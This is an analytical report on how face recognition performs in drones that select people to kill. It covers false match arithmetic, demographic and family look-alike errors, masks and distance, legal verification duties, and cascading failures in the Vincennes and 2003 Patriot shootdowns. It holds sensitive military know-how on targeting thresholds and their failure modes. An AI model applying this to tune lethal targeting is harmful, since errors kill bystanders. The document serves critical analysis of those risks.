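A false match rate applies to one comparison, but the drone makes a comparison for everyone it sees. Let *f* be the false match rate and *N* the number of passers-by, none of whom is the fighter. The chance that one passer-by does not match is 1 − *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that nobody matches is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so the chance of at least one false match is

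1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

Even if a drone's software falsely matches only 1 in 10,000 strangers to the target, the drone will probably find somebody to attack among 10,000 passers-by. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent.

The number of false matches depends on the number of comparisons, and a drone that carries photographs of twenty fighters makes twenty times as many comparisons as a drone that carries one. Grother gives the civilian example of a casino that checks its visitors against 500 known cheats. At a false match rate of one in a million, 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alarms.

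With good photographs, the best software makes far fewer than one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a developer's summary of NIST results, covers searches for police photographs in a database of 12 million. At a threshold where 0.3 per cent of searches for people not in the database wrongly returned a match, the best algorithm missed 0.12 per cent of the people who were in it, and Neurotechnology's missed 0.65 per cent. Dividing 0.3 per cent by 12 million comparisons gives roughly one false match in four billion. This conversion is crude, because some algorithms do not search a database by making separate comparisons. If a drone could achieve that rate, it would make a false match in a crowd of 10,000 about once in 400,000 missions.

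NIST repeats these tests regularly, and in August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in the latest round. According to Grother, a search with a recent leading algorithm will always succeed if the person is in the database and the photograph is fairly recent, unmanipulated and of adequate quality. His exceptions include twins and differences between population groups. Both matter a great deal when a weapon searches a particular street.

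### Who falsely matches whom

The formula gives every passer-by the same chance of matching the photograph. But people of the same age, sex and origin match each other far more often than people picked at random, and most people in a market may share the fighter's origin.

NIST measures how often face recognition algorithms mistake one person for another of the same sex, age group and region of birth by comparing high-quality frontal portraits of such pairs. For each algorithm, it sets one threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000, then calculates the rate for each group. Grother shows the results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. It falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, about 1 in 1,550 pairs of West African men of the same age, and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

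The table applies some of these rates to a street where everyone belongs to the same group as the person in the photograph, but that person is absent.

| False match rate | Group | Chance of a false match among 300 people | Chance among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | the example above | 3% | 63% |
| 1 in 16,000 | Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 2% | 46% |
| 1 in 1,550 | West African men aged 20 to 35 | 18% | 99.8% |
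| 1 in 200 | Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 78% | almost 100% |

The last three rows use the same algorithm at the same threshold. A manufacturer who had tested the drone on Polish soldiers could honestly report a low error rate, but an operator who relied on that figure in West Africa would underestimate the error rate per comparison by a factor of about ten.

According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches come mainly from anatomical similarity and occur even in pristine images, so poor photography does not explain these differences. An algorithm may also give one group higher scores in all comparisons, for instance because its training images included too few people from that group. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. According to Grother's summary, it found higher false match rates among women, East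 Asians, Africans, the old and the very young, and most algorithms submitted since then still show some such pattern.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. In a separate experiment, NIST searched for visa-style photographs of about 654,000 people in a database of border-crossing photographs of about 350,000. One algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. For another, no group's rate was more than three times that of the Eastern European women. The 200-fold figure overstates the difference per comparison, because the database held more than three times as many East Asian as Eastern European women and so gave the software more chances to err, but the gap is still large after dividing by three. An armed force that chose its software by average accuracy alone could easily buy an algorithm with a large gap between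 groups.

Counting the people in each group separately gives a better forecast. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) does this for a database search by multiplying the number of people in each group by that group's false match rate against the person in question, then adding the results. The same calculation works for people on a street as long as the rates are small.

Suppose that 300 people will pass the drone. Of these, 250 differ from the fighter in age, sex or origin, with a one in a million chance each of being falsely matched to him. The other 50 are men of his age and origin, with a 1 in 1,500 chance each. The chance of at least one false match is a little over 3 per cent, nearly all of it from the 50 men. If the fighter's brother takes the place of one of these men and has a one in five chance of scoring above the threshold, the total rises to about 23 per cent.

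The formula can also overstate the chance of a false match, because every comparison in a mission uses the same reference photograph. An average false match rate of 1 in 10,000 could arise if 99 photographs out of 100 never produced a false match, while the hundredth, perhaps a blurred one, matched one stranger in every hundred. In a crowd of 10,000, the blurred photograph would produce about a hundred false matches and the others none. Across all missions, the chance of any false match would be about 1 per cent, instead of the 63 per cent the formula gives. But an operator who doesn't know which kind of photograph the drone is carrying can't tell whether a false match on that mission is almost certain or won't happen.

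### Twins, brothers and cousins

Close relatives are the hardest people to tell apart from a target. In searches of 12 million police photographs, Grother finds that some pairs of photographs recorded as different people score as high as two photographs of one person. Some of these pairs show one person mistakenly recorded under two names. The rest show twins and siblings, and any threshold high enough to exclude them would also reject many true matches.

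NIST (2022) examined how well algorithms distinguish identical and fraternal twins, using pictures from immigration records and from Twins Days, an American festival for twins. In earlier experiments with 126 pairs of identical twins, all seven algorithms tested were significantly worse at telling the twins apart than at telling other people apart. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger's face can unlock someone's phone at less than one in a million, but warns that the chance is higher for twins and for siblings who look alike.

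According to Grother, about 0.7 per cent of people in the United States have an identical twin, compared with 0.5 per cent in West Africa and 0.3 per cent in East Asia. Brothers are far more common, but NIST calculates its group error rates by pairing people by sex, age and region, not by family. An operator therefore cannot use those rates to estimate the risk that a weapon will mistake a target's brother for the target.

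Relatives are also likely to be nearby. Intelligence officers often expect to find a wanted man at home, at a wedding or at a funeral, where his brothers, sons and cousins gather. The risk of a false match might be higher there than in a crowd of strangers ten times larger at a railway station.

### Test photographs and weapon images

NIST based its group figures on much better photographs than a drone would take. The visa-style pictures were taken with a dedicated camera and an attendant present, and show people facing forward in good light without glasses. A drone in flight may capture a face for a second from above.

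NIST's nearest equivalent is a test of video in which people are not posing for the camera and some of the footage comes from drones. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) reports results for 31 algorithms from 11 developers. In footage from a sports arena, the best algorithm of 2015 missed 24 per cent of the people it should have recognised, and the best of 2024 missed 3 per cent. In television footage of celebrities, where many faces are turned away from the camera, the miss rate fell from 62 to 20 per cent. This is impressive progress, but miss rates still differ widely between datasets, so an operator would need results from images like those the drone will take.

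Grother shows that bad images can cause false matches as well as misses. In one example, an image of only 32 by 24 pixels scores highly against a picture of somebody else. A mask, a steep angle or a long distance can therefore change both the chance of finding the fighter and the risk to strangers.

The drone may also fail to recognise the fighter if the only reference photograph dates from his schooldays. Grother reports that one algorithm from 2024 missed about 22 per cent of males first photographed in their early teens when searches were run ten years later. A commander might compensate by lowering the match threshold, but that would increase the risk that the drone mistakes someone who resembles the boy in the photograph for the target.

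### Whether a match can justify an attack

In a war between uniformed armies, which soldier an attack kills seldom matters legally, because nearly all of them are lawful targets. Face recognition matters when an armed force wants to kill a named person, usually a member of an armed group who dresses like a civilian. If a drone kills the wrong man and he is also a lawful target, the mistake does not by itself break the rule of distinction. If he is a civilian, the legal question is whether those responsible did enough to verify who he was.

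Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, but they need not be absolutely certain. Lawyers who defend the use of face recognition in targeting conclude that the software need not be perfect to be lawful. But they accept that an attacker who relied on software that was too unreliable might violate a duty of care. A mistaken attack could then count as indiscriminate, and the resulting death as an arbitrary killing under human rights law.

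How reliable the software must be is unsettled, and a score threshold alone cannot settle it, because a match shows only that an image scored above that threshold. To judge how likely it is that the man in the image is the fighter, someone has to know how often local people produce such scores, whether the fighter has relatives nearby and, for the base-rate reasons given earlier, how likely he was to be there at all. If an informant has just seen the fighter enter an isolated house alone, that sighting and a strong match might well be enough to justify an attack. The same score from a crowded street, with no other evidence, seems a poor basis for one.

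Defenders of the technology generally expect a match to be one piece of intelligence among several. To test the role of human confirmation, they compare two hypothetical missions. In one, a drone recognises the target and a commander on the ground orders soldiers to fire. In the other, the drone finds a woman alone in a secluded place, recognises her and kills her without further human action. They see no legal difference between the missions if the soldiers in the first fire as soon as they learn of the match. A human makes the attack safer only if they have the time and means to check the match.

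They then argue that even this check may become unnecessary. They put human accuracy at recognising faces at 97.53 per cent, and see little reason to insist on human confirmation once software does better in field conditions, especially when time is short. Tired and frightened soldiers do make mistakes that software does not, and Grother also considers software far superior to people at recognising strangers. But overall accuracy is not enough to decide whether to keep human confirmation, because a second check is most useful when it catches errors the first one misses. Grother says people may be better than software at telling twins and siblings apart, if the images are good enough, and at spotting a small feature that rules a person out. A person who is less accurate than the software overall could still notice that the target's brother has a scar, and so prevent an error the software would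 make every time.

Doubt has legal consequences too, because the law presumes that people are civilians. If the only reason to attack a man is that he is supposedly the named fighter, doubt about his identity is also doubt about his status, and the attackers should hold fire unless they can resolve it. A soldier can make that judgment on the spot. An autonomous weapon with a single threshold of 0.75 has no category for doubt, since it attacks at a score of 0.751 but not at 0.749. Designers could add a band of scores just above the threshold within which the weapon waits for a better image or calls off the attack, but somebody would still have to set the width of that band in advance.

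The post on the ICRC blog rejects any use of face recognition for choosing targets. It cites British police trials in which about 95 per cent of the people flagged were not the people the police wanted. Those trials are old, and a high share of false alarms is to be expected when hardly anyone in a crowd is on the wanted list. The post also warns that nobody could tell which minorities a targeting system would mistake for lawful targets. NIST's results partly answer this concern, because NIST can measure which groups an algorithm confuses without knowing how the algorithm works. But NIST can do this only because it has millions of photographs with reliable records of who is in them, which an army entering an unfamiliar country may lack.

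The post's other objection, that nobody can reverse a killing, is harder to answer. Police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks after false facial recognition matches, but both men could contest the mistake, which a person killed in error cannot do.

### Face recognition in existing weapons

Little is publicly known about face recognition in weapons. American forces began using biometrics on a large scale in Afghanistan more than two decades ago, at first to protect their own troops. More recently, armed forces have used face recognition to look for hostages in Gaza and to identify the dead and prisoners of war in Ukraine. Some states reportedly own drones that can use it to find targets. Far less is publicly known about whether anyone has used it to select a person for attack, and nothing about what threshold an armed force would require on the battlefield.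 Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the risk to bystanders from any particular military system, and an operator would have to get the figures from the manufacturer or the force's own tests.

### Before launching at a face

To predict how often the drone will mistake other people for the target, the operator should know the false match rate at the threshold in use, measured on the drone's software version and on images like those its camera will produce. A threshold given only as a score or a "high confidence" setting is not enough to make this prediction.

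The operator also needs the false-match rate for the people who live where the drone will fly. The most direct way to estimate it is to compare the fighter's reference photograph with local faces before launch, but confirming a low rate takes many faces. If a test on 3,000 randomly chosen local people produces no match, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000 (by the rule of thumb that the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of people tested). At that rate, a street of 300 people would produce at least one false match about a quarter of the time. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million faces with no match.

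Intelligence staff may be able to find out whether the fighter has brothers or grown sons who look like him, and where they live. If they can get a photograph of one of them, they can compare it with the fighter's and see how close the score comes to the threshold. If it is close, the commander would do better to wait until the fighter is far from his family, or to use a weapon whose operator can look at the man before firing. If nobody knows anything about his family, the operator should not assume he has none.

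Finally, the operator has to know what the drone does when two candidates have similar scores. Grother illustrates the problem with a search that returns scores of 3.142 and 2.998. A human reviewer who sees both would notice that they are nearly tied, but a fully automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the higher one. Designers could make the drone hold fire unless the best candidate scores well above the next. This would help if the fighter and his brother were standing side by side, but not if the brother came down the street ten minutes earlier, because the drone would have nobody to compare him with.

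## Faces that are only partly visible

A camera rarely gets a clear, frontal view of people's faces in a market street. The fighter may wrap a scarf over his nose and mouth, shade his eyes with a hand, or stand under an awning, and a drone high above him may capture mostly hair. In *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, Rosenzweig and Pacholska (2025) report that face recognition has a success rate of over 99 per cent in ideal conditions, but that errors can reach 20 per cent or more when the person was moving in the photograph or the background was unclear.

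A weapon with a poor view of a face may fail to recognize the fighter it is looking for, or it may kill somebody else by mistake. Which error is more likely depends on things the operator can partly find out beforehand, including how good the reference photograph is.

### What a scarf does to the score

The software makes its template from whatever the image contains. If a scarf hides the fighter's nose, mouth and chin, the template reflects his eyes, his forehead and the scarf, so it is less like the template of his bare face and his similarity score falls. Distance also lowers the score, because fewer pixels cover the face. A helmet, a deep shadow or a steep angle hides other parts of the face.

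Strangers' scores usually fall a little as well when the reference photograph is good. But Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition*, found that neural networks give similar templates to very poor images, whoever is in them. When they blurred, shrank or covered photographs of different people, the templates moved into a single cluster. A system can therefore match two bad images of different people and fail to match a good and a bad image of the same man. *Probabilistic Face Embeddings* (2019) had reported the same two errors.

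If intelligence staff have a clear portrait of the fighter, a scarf mostly helps him escape. But if they have only a blurred video still of him wearing a scarf, the drone may match it to other people in scarves.

### Keeping or lowering the threshold

Covered faces make it harder for a designer to avoid both missing the fighter and wrongly matching strangers. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 strangers pass the drone, and 200 of them have covered faces.

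| Threshold | Chance of recognising the fighter in a scarf | Strangers who match | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 for everyone | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.65 for everyone | 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.65 for covered faces, 0.75 for the rest | 90% | 1 in 1,000 covered, 1 in 100,000 uncovered | 19% |

Lowering the threshold for everyone is a very bad trade-off here. Lowering it only for covered faces is less bad, but the software must reliably estimate how much of each face is visible. *PLGSA-Transformer* (2026) describes a system that adjusts its threshold in this way. Its estimates of how much was hidden all fell between 0.43 and 0.52, so the threshold varied only from 0.367 to 0.370. The estimates also did not separate correct matches from wrong ones. Better training data might improve the estimates.

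### Tests on masks

The COVID-19 pandemic led NIST to test how masks affect face recognition. For *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), it drew digital masks on travellers' photographs and ran 152 algorithms on 6.2 million images. When set to accept one impostor in 100,000, the best algorithms failed to match about 0.3 per cent of unmasked travellers and about 5 per cent of travellers with masks over about 70 per cent of the face. Some algorithms that failed to match fewer than 1 per cent of unmasked travellers failed on 10 to 40 per cent of masked ones.

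For the median recent algorithm, misses rose about sixfold when a mask left the nose bare and about thirtyfold when it reached almost to the eyes. Many algorithms also did worse with black or red masks than with white or light blue ones, and NIST did not know why.

When only the new picture showed a mask, false matches usually fell slightly. When both pictures showed masks, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. At a threshold that normally accepts one stranger in 100,000, checking 300 people with covered faces would then carry a 3 to 26 per cent chance of a false match, instead of 0.3 per cent. Two of the algorithms avoided this increase almost entirely, so an armed force could choose software that does the same.

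Masks still cause many misses in recent tests. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models for airport security on 100,000 pairs of faces, allowing one false acceptance in 10,000. Masks cut accuracy from 99.1 to 80.9 per cent for a large model that had not trained on them, and from 96.9 to 65.1 per cent for a smaller one. The best model, which had trained on masked faces, reached 90.1 per cent. To keep the false acceptance rate the same on masked faces, the threshold had to be slightly higher for the first model and slightly lower for the second, so masks can raise or lower strangers' scores depending on the software. On another benchmark, *LVFace* (2025) reports about 94 per cent for leading models on masked faces, compared with up to 98.5 per cent on the main set.

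### Distance and height

Airport passengers stand close to the camera and look at it, but for *GaitFace* (2026), Komaty, Luevano and colleagues filmed 70 volunteers from up to 100 metres away. With a long zoom lens, a face was about 210 by 250 pixels, and the four systems they tested missed only 0.4 to 2.5 per cent of people.

Without the zoom, a face at 100 metres was 18 by 22 pixels. From ground level, the best systems recognised about 80 per cent of people, but only after combining 40 frames of video. From the third floor, at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common, both error rates were 37 to 44 per cent, not far from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The zoom camera was on the same floor, so height alone does not explain the failure, though the volunteers had paused to face that camera.

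The volunteers' match scores against their own photographs rose steadily as they walked towards a camera. At the far end of the path, those scores overlapped so heavily with the scores for wrong people that no threshold could have separated the two groups. The model with the fewest misses through the zoom lens did worse on tiny faces than a much smaller model. A commander who chose a model by its results on good photographs could therefore choose the wrong one for a high-flying drone.

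Good lenses extend the range considerably. Hom and colleagues report that, with a long lens and cooperative subjects, software can recognise people at 300 metres even in turbulent air, but does much worse at 650 metres. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, a system for footage taken from up to a kilometre away and from drones. In a NIST test on such footage, with a threshold that gave false alarms in 1 per cent of searches, FarSight missed 32 per cent of the people it should have found, while two commercial systems missed 53 and 66 per cent.

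An armed force will find little public data for checking its own drone. The survey *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025) reports that extremely few collections of faces filmed from the air are public. The one it calls the most realistic contains 58 people.

### Refusing to decide

An obvious safeguard is to reject images that are too poor to compare. Developers already sell software that checks face images for defects, and NIST tests it, most recently in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2025). But an image's appearance is an imperfect guide to whether a particular recogniser can use it. *TransFIRA+* (2026) notes that modern software can still recognise people in many long-range frames that look badly degraded. Accepting an unusable image is more dangerous than rejecting a usable one. Deng and colleagues point out that an image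 may contain enough detail to show that a face is present but too little to identify the person.

They therefore measured how far each template lay from the cluster of unrecognisable faces, and had the system return "unsure" when that distance was too small. In their main experiment they treated every unsure case as a non-match, because of the risk of false matches. This cut the error rate by 58 per cent on one benchmark, with the system set to allow one false match in 100,000.

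A weapon should hold fire when its face recognition result is "unsure". But a fighter can then protect himself by keeping his face covered, which gives his enemies a reason to relax the rule. The rule also doesn't protect a target's brother, who could be mistaken for the target even when his face is clearly visible.

If a drone carries photographs of several wanted people, one of them will always be the closest match to a passer-by, even if the passer-by is not among them. Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, tested how well software can tell whether the person it sees is in its database. A conventional score threshold gave the right answer only about 71 to 72 per cent of the time. They instead looked at where the top candidate's other photographs ranked, because those should also come near the top if the candidate really is the person in the image.

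With a modern recogniser, this method was right 98 per cent of the time on good images and 93 per cent on faces shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. With an older one, it did no better than chance on the shrunken faces. The method also needs several photographs of each wanted person and photographs of other people to rank them against, but the drone over the market has only one photograph of one man.

### More frames and invented chins

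Video gives the software several images of the same face. Komaty and colleagues got better results as they combined more frames, and Deng and colleagues cut errors by a further 24 per cent on one benchmark by giving more weight to the most recognisable images. But if a man wears a scarf over his chin, every frame lacks the same part of his face, so forty frames provide much less than forty independent pieces of evidence.

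Combining frames also requires a tracker, software that follows each person from one frame to the next. Liu and colleagues showed a standard tracker swapping people's identities after they crossed paths, and built a correction for it. A swap could lead an armed drone to kill the wrong man even after a correct match. The drone might recognise the fighter, lose him behind a cart, and follow whoever comes out on the other side. It would still have logged a correct match.

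Some software tries to restore what the camera could not capture. FarSight's developers warn that restoration can invent features. They designed their method to avoid this, but it raised recognition only from 62.9 to 64.1 per cent.

Filling in a covered face with generative AI is far worse. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, had commercial image generators "unmask" photographs of 91 US senators. A recogniser failed to match 8.1 per cent of the results to the senators' portraits at a threshold meant to give one false match in 100, and 52.3 per cent at a threshold meant to give one in a million. A hundred reconstructions of the same senator scored from 0.29 to 0.54, so with a threshold of 0.4 the decision to strike could depend on which version the generator produced.

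### When the weapon stops looking for a face

Designers can also have the software use whatever part of the face is still visible. *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks for a mask and, if it finds one, re-ranks the most likely candidates using only the upper half of the face. With an older recogniser, this raised the share of masked people identified correctly from 59.5 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 95.6 per cent for unmasked people. The mask check was wrong for about one image in twenty.

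In a weapon, such a switch would change the target profile during the mission. The drone would then search for anyone with eyes and a forehead like the fighter's, and a threshold chosen for whole faces might accept far more people. The operator would see a match and a score as usual, unless the designers had added a warning.

The change is larger when software relies more on the body. FarSight combines face, gait (the way a person walks) and body shape, and automatically gives more weight to whichever it rates most reliable. Liu and colleagues report how often it confirmed the right person in difficult footage, at a setting that wrongly accepts one comparison in 1,000.

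| What the software used | Face visible | Face hidden or unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 66.4% | 30.7% |
| Gait | 66.3% | 61.2% |
| Body shape | 55.4% | 47.8% |
| All three | 83.1% | 65.0% |

When the face is visible, combining several cues works much better than using the face alone, which is a good argument for combining them. When the face is hidden, the combination is only about four points better than gait alone, so the operator may believe that the drone is recognising people by their faces when it is relying mostly on gait.

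Gait recognition may also be far less accurate on footage unlike the footage a model was trained on. FarSight was trained on footage much like its test footage. The models tested by Komaty and colleagues were not, and the best gait model picked the right person only 29 per cent of the time on average, and about 24 per cent when people had changed their jackets. An armed force would also need video of the fighter walking, which it may not have.

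Clothing and phones are weaker substitutes. A jacket that an informant described in the morning may be on someone else by the afternoon, and a phone signal locates only the handset, which the fighter may have lent to a relative. These cues can support a partial face match, but if they can replace it, the weapon will attack whoever has the jacket or the phone, even if that person is not the man the commander approved as a target. Designers could prevent this by requiring a minimum face-match score regardless of the other cues.

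### Finding the limits before launch

The operator needs to know from what height and angle the drone's software can recognize a face, and which parts of the face must be showing. Ngan and colleagues advise owners of face recognition systems to measure accuracy on their own images, with real masks. An armed force could do this by flying the drone unarmed over volunteers in scarves and helmets, using reference photographs as poor as the one it has of the fighter. It should count false matches as well as misses.

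The operator also has to know what the drone does when no face meets its threshold for a match. It might keep searching, return, or attack the best candidate it has found, and its behaviour could change as its battery runs down. If it must attack somebody before it lands, it may attack a person whose match is too weak to meet the threshold set at launch.

Finally, the manufacturer should list everything the software can use in place of the face, and let the operator switch each item off. The commander should approve any item that stays on, because each adds people whom the weapon might attack. If nobody can say what goes into the score, the operator should assume that the drone may strike anyone in the street whose coat, phone or walk resembles the fighter's.

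## How system complexity limits prediction

A weapon can strike the wrong person even when nearly all of its parts work as designed. An operator may know how a drone's camera, face recognition software and warhead each behave but still be unable to predict how they will behave together.

### How one error passes through the chain

Suppose an unarmed drone searches the market for the fighter while an armed drone waits some distance away. A strike then depends on a sensor, a tracker, a classifier, a data link and fire control software.

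The sensor, a camera, loses half a second of video when sunlight flashes off a windscreen just as the fighter passes a porter. The tracker, which gives each moving person a number, had labelled the fighter track 14. After the flash, it attaches that number to the porter. The classifier had already matched the fighter's face to the photograph, and that result stays with track 14. The data link sends the armed drone a track number, a position and a similarity score of 0.81, but no picture. The fire control software checks that the score is above the threshold and the position is inside the street, then fires at the porter.

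The camera failed for only half a second. The tracker then followed its usual rule for bridging short gaps, and the other parts correctly processed the data they received. The error became harder to detect as it passed from one part to the next. The camera's picture shows a porter, but a person supervising the armed drone would see only a strong match.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, recount that the ship's combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number, while the old one now belonged to an American naval aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain did not know this. He heard that the airliner was descending, although the ship's system showed it climbing. Bode and Watts think the change of number helped to cause the mistake.

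### Why multiplying reliabilities can mislead

If each of the five parts works on 98 per cent of missions, and they fail independently, the chance that all five work is 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. With twenty such parts it would be about 67 per cent.

Real failures are often not independent, because parts share the same weather, power supply, software and enemy. Fog can blur the camera's picture, make the tracker lose people and lower the classifier's scores at the same time. Shared causes do not necessarily make the chain fail more often. If all five parts always failed on the same missions, the chain would work on 98 per cent of all missions. But the failures would be concentrated in fog, so that average would be little help to an operator launching into fog.

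A second check adds much less protection when both checks can fail for the same reason. Suppose a designer requires a second drone to confirm every match, and each drone falsely matches one stranger in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would falsely match the same stranger only once in a million. But both drones use the same photograph and software, so a man who looks enough like the targeted fighter to cause a false match on the first drone may well cause one on the second. If that happens half the time, both drones will falsely match one stranger in 2,000, which is 500 times the rate the designer would expect from independent errors.

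The multiplication also assumes that the whole system fails only when a part fails, so it misses cases in which every part meets its specification but the specifications do not fit together. In *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025) warn that an unexpected output from one component can have a domino effect on others, and that the causes are hard to trace because the dependencies between parts are not always direct. An operator would have to anticipate these causes before launch, without the months an investigator has to trace them after an accident.

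### The British Tornado

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them by flight path and other characteristics, and the crew see the results as symbols on a screen. The system also sends aircraft a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Each interceptor missile carries its own radar and adjusts its course in flight, according to MIT Technology Review. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

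In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq and killed its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The symbol on their screen showed the supposed missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

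The inquiry found no single failure that explained the deaths. The table lists the main things that contributed.

| Part of the system | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| The Tornado's IFF equipment | It had a fault, probably in the power supply, that the crew did not know about |
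| The battery's IFF equipment | It could send the encrypted query, but lacked the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
| Training | Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms |
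| Airspace planning | The published route home took no account of where the batteries could fire |

Several of these factors would probably not have mattered alone. A working encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the engagement. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Better communications would have made the crew more likely to recognise it as friendly.

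The American investigation focused more on the aircraft. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment, found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and led to no charges or discipline. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The British explanation seems better, because electronic equipment fails fairly often and a sound air defence system should not depend on one transmitter to protect a friendly crew.

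### The American F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot who was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to the official summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone more confident that the aircraft was a missile, and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain why the jet was mistaken for a missile, which would fly much faster.

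Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for decades and helped to assess both incidents. His explanation in *Patriot Wars* begins with radar interference, which had produced a false missile track. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battle from the command centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready."

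By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to get the launchers ready. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying the launchers removed the last barrier to firing, and the first available launcher fired an interceptor at the track. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit. It turned on its own seeker and detected White's aircraft instead.

This differs from the official summary, in which the centre ordered the launch. Hawley was writing fourteen years later, but he had studied the incidents from inside the Army, and his account explains more than the short summary. If he is right, a new safeguard, a known operating mode and an ordinary order combined to produce an attack that the officer did not intend. Separate tests of the standby procedure and the automatic mode could easily have missed this interaction.

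The two batteries' reports also appeared to confirm each other independently. If the same interference affected both radars, the second report added hardly any evidence but still made an attack more likely.

The official findings on responsibility were mixed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports, without giving details, that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch, and he considered the recommendation unfair hindsight. Central Command, which ran the war, said no disciplinary action was warranted.

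### Rare failures and a crowded sky

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's whole record in the war and judged the system a substantial success against ballistic missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts all nine as destroyed.

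The board also found serious weaknesses. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Data links between air defence systems were so limited that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war it engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

With some 60 batteries watching those flights, the board estimated that there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, but those two made up 18 per cent of Patriot's eleven engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. The share of attacks that hit the wrong target depended heavily on how few real targets there were, as it does when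 there are few fighters in a crowd of civilians.

In a third incident, a Patriot battery locked its radar onto an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Nobody died, but the case shows that an automated system can also provoke a dangerous reaction from someone who isn't operating it.

### Lessons from other air defence failures

Bode and Watts compared 28 air defence systems and studied several mistaken shootdowns in detail. They conclude that automation has changed the operator's job from controlling a weapon to monitoring one, a role they call "minimal but impossibly complex". The operator may have little to do for hours, then only seconds or minutes to notice that the machine is wrong. The battle management software of the Patriot air defence system alone has more than 3.5 million lines of code.

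They argue that operators need to understand how the system selects targets (including its known weaknesses), understand the situation around it, and be able to question its output. Automation bias makes people less likely to question it. Patriot crews often did not understand how their system selected targets, and this was avoidable. The Army knew that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but treated this as a software problem that it would soon fix, and did not properly warn the crews. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), twelve years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

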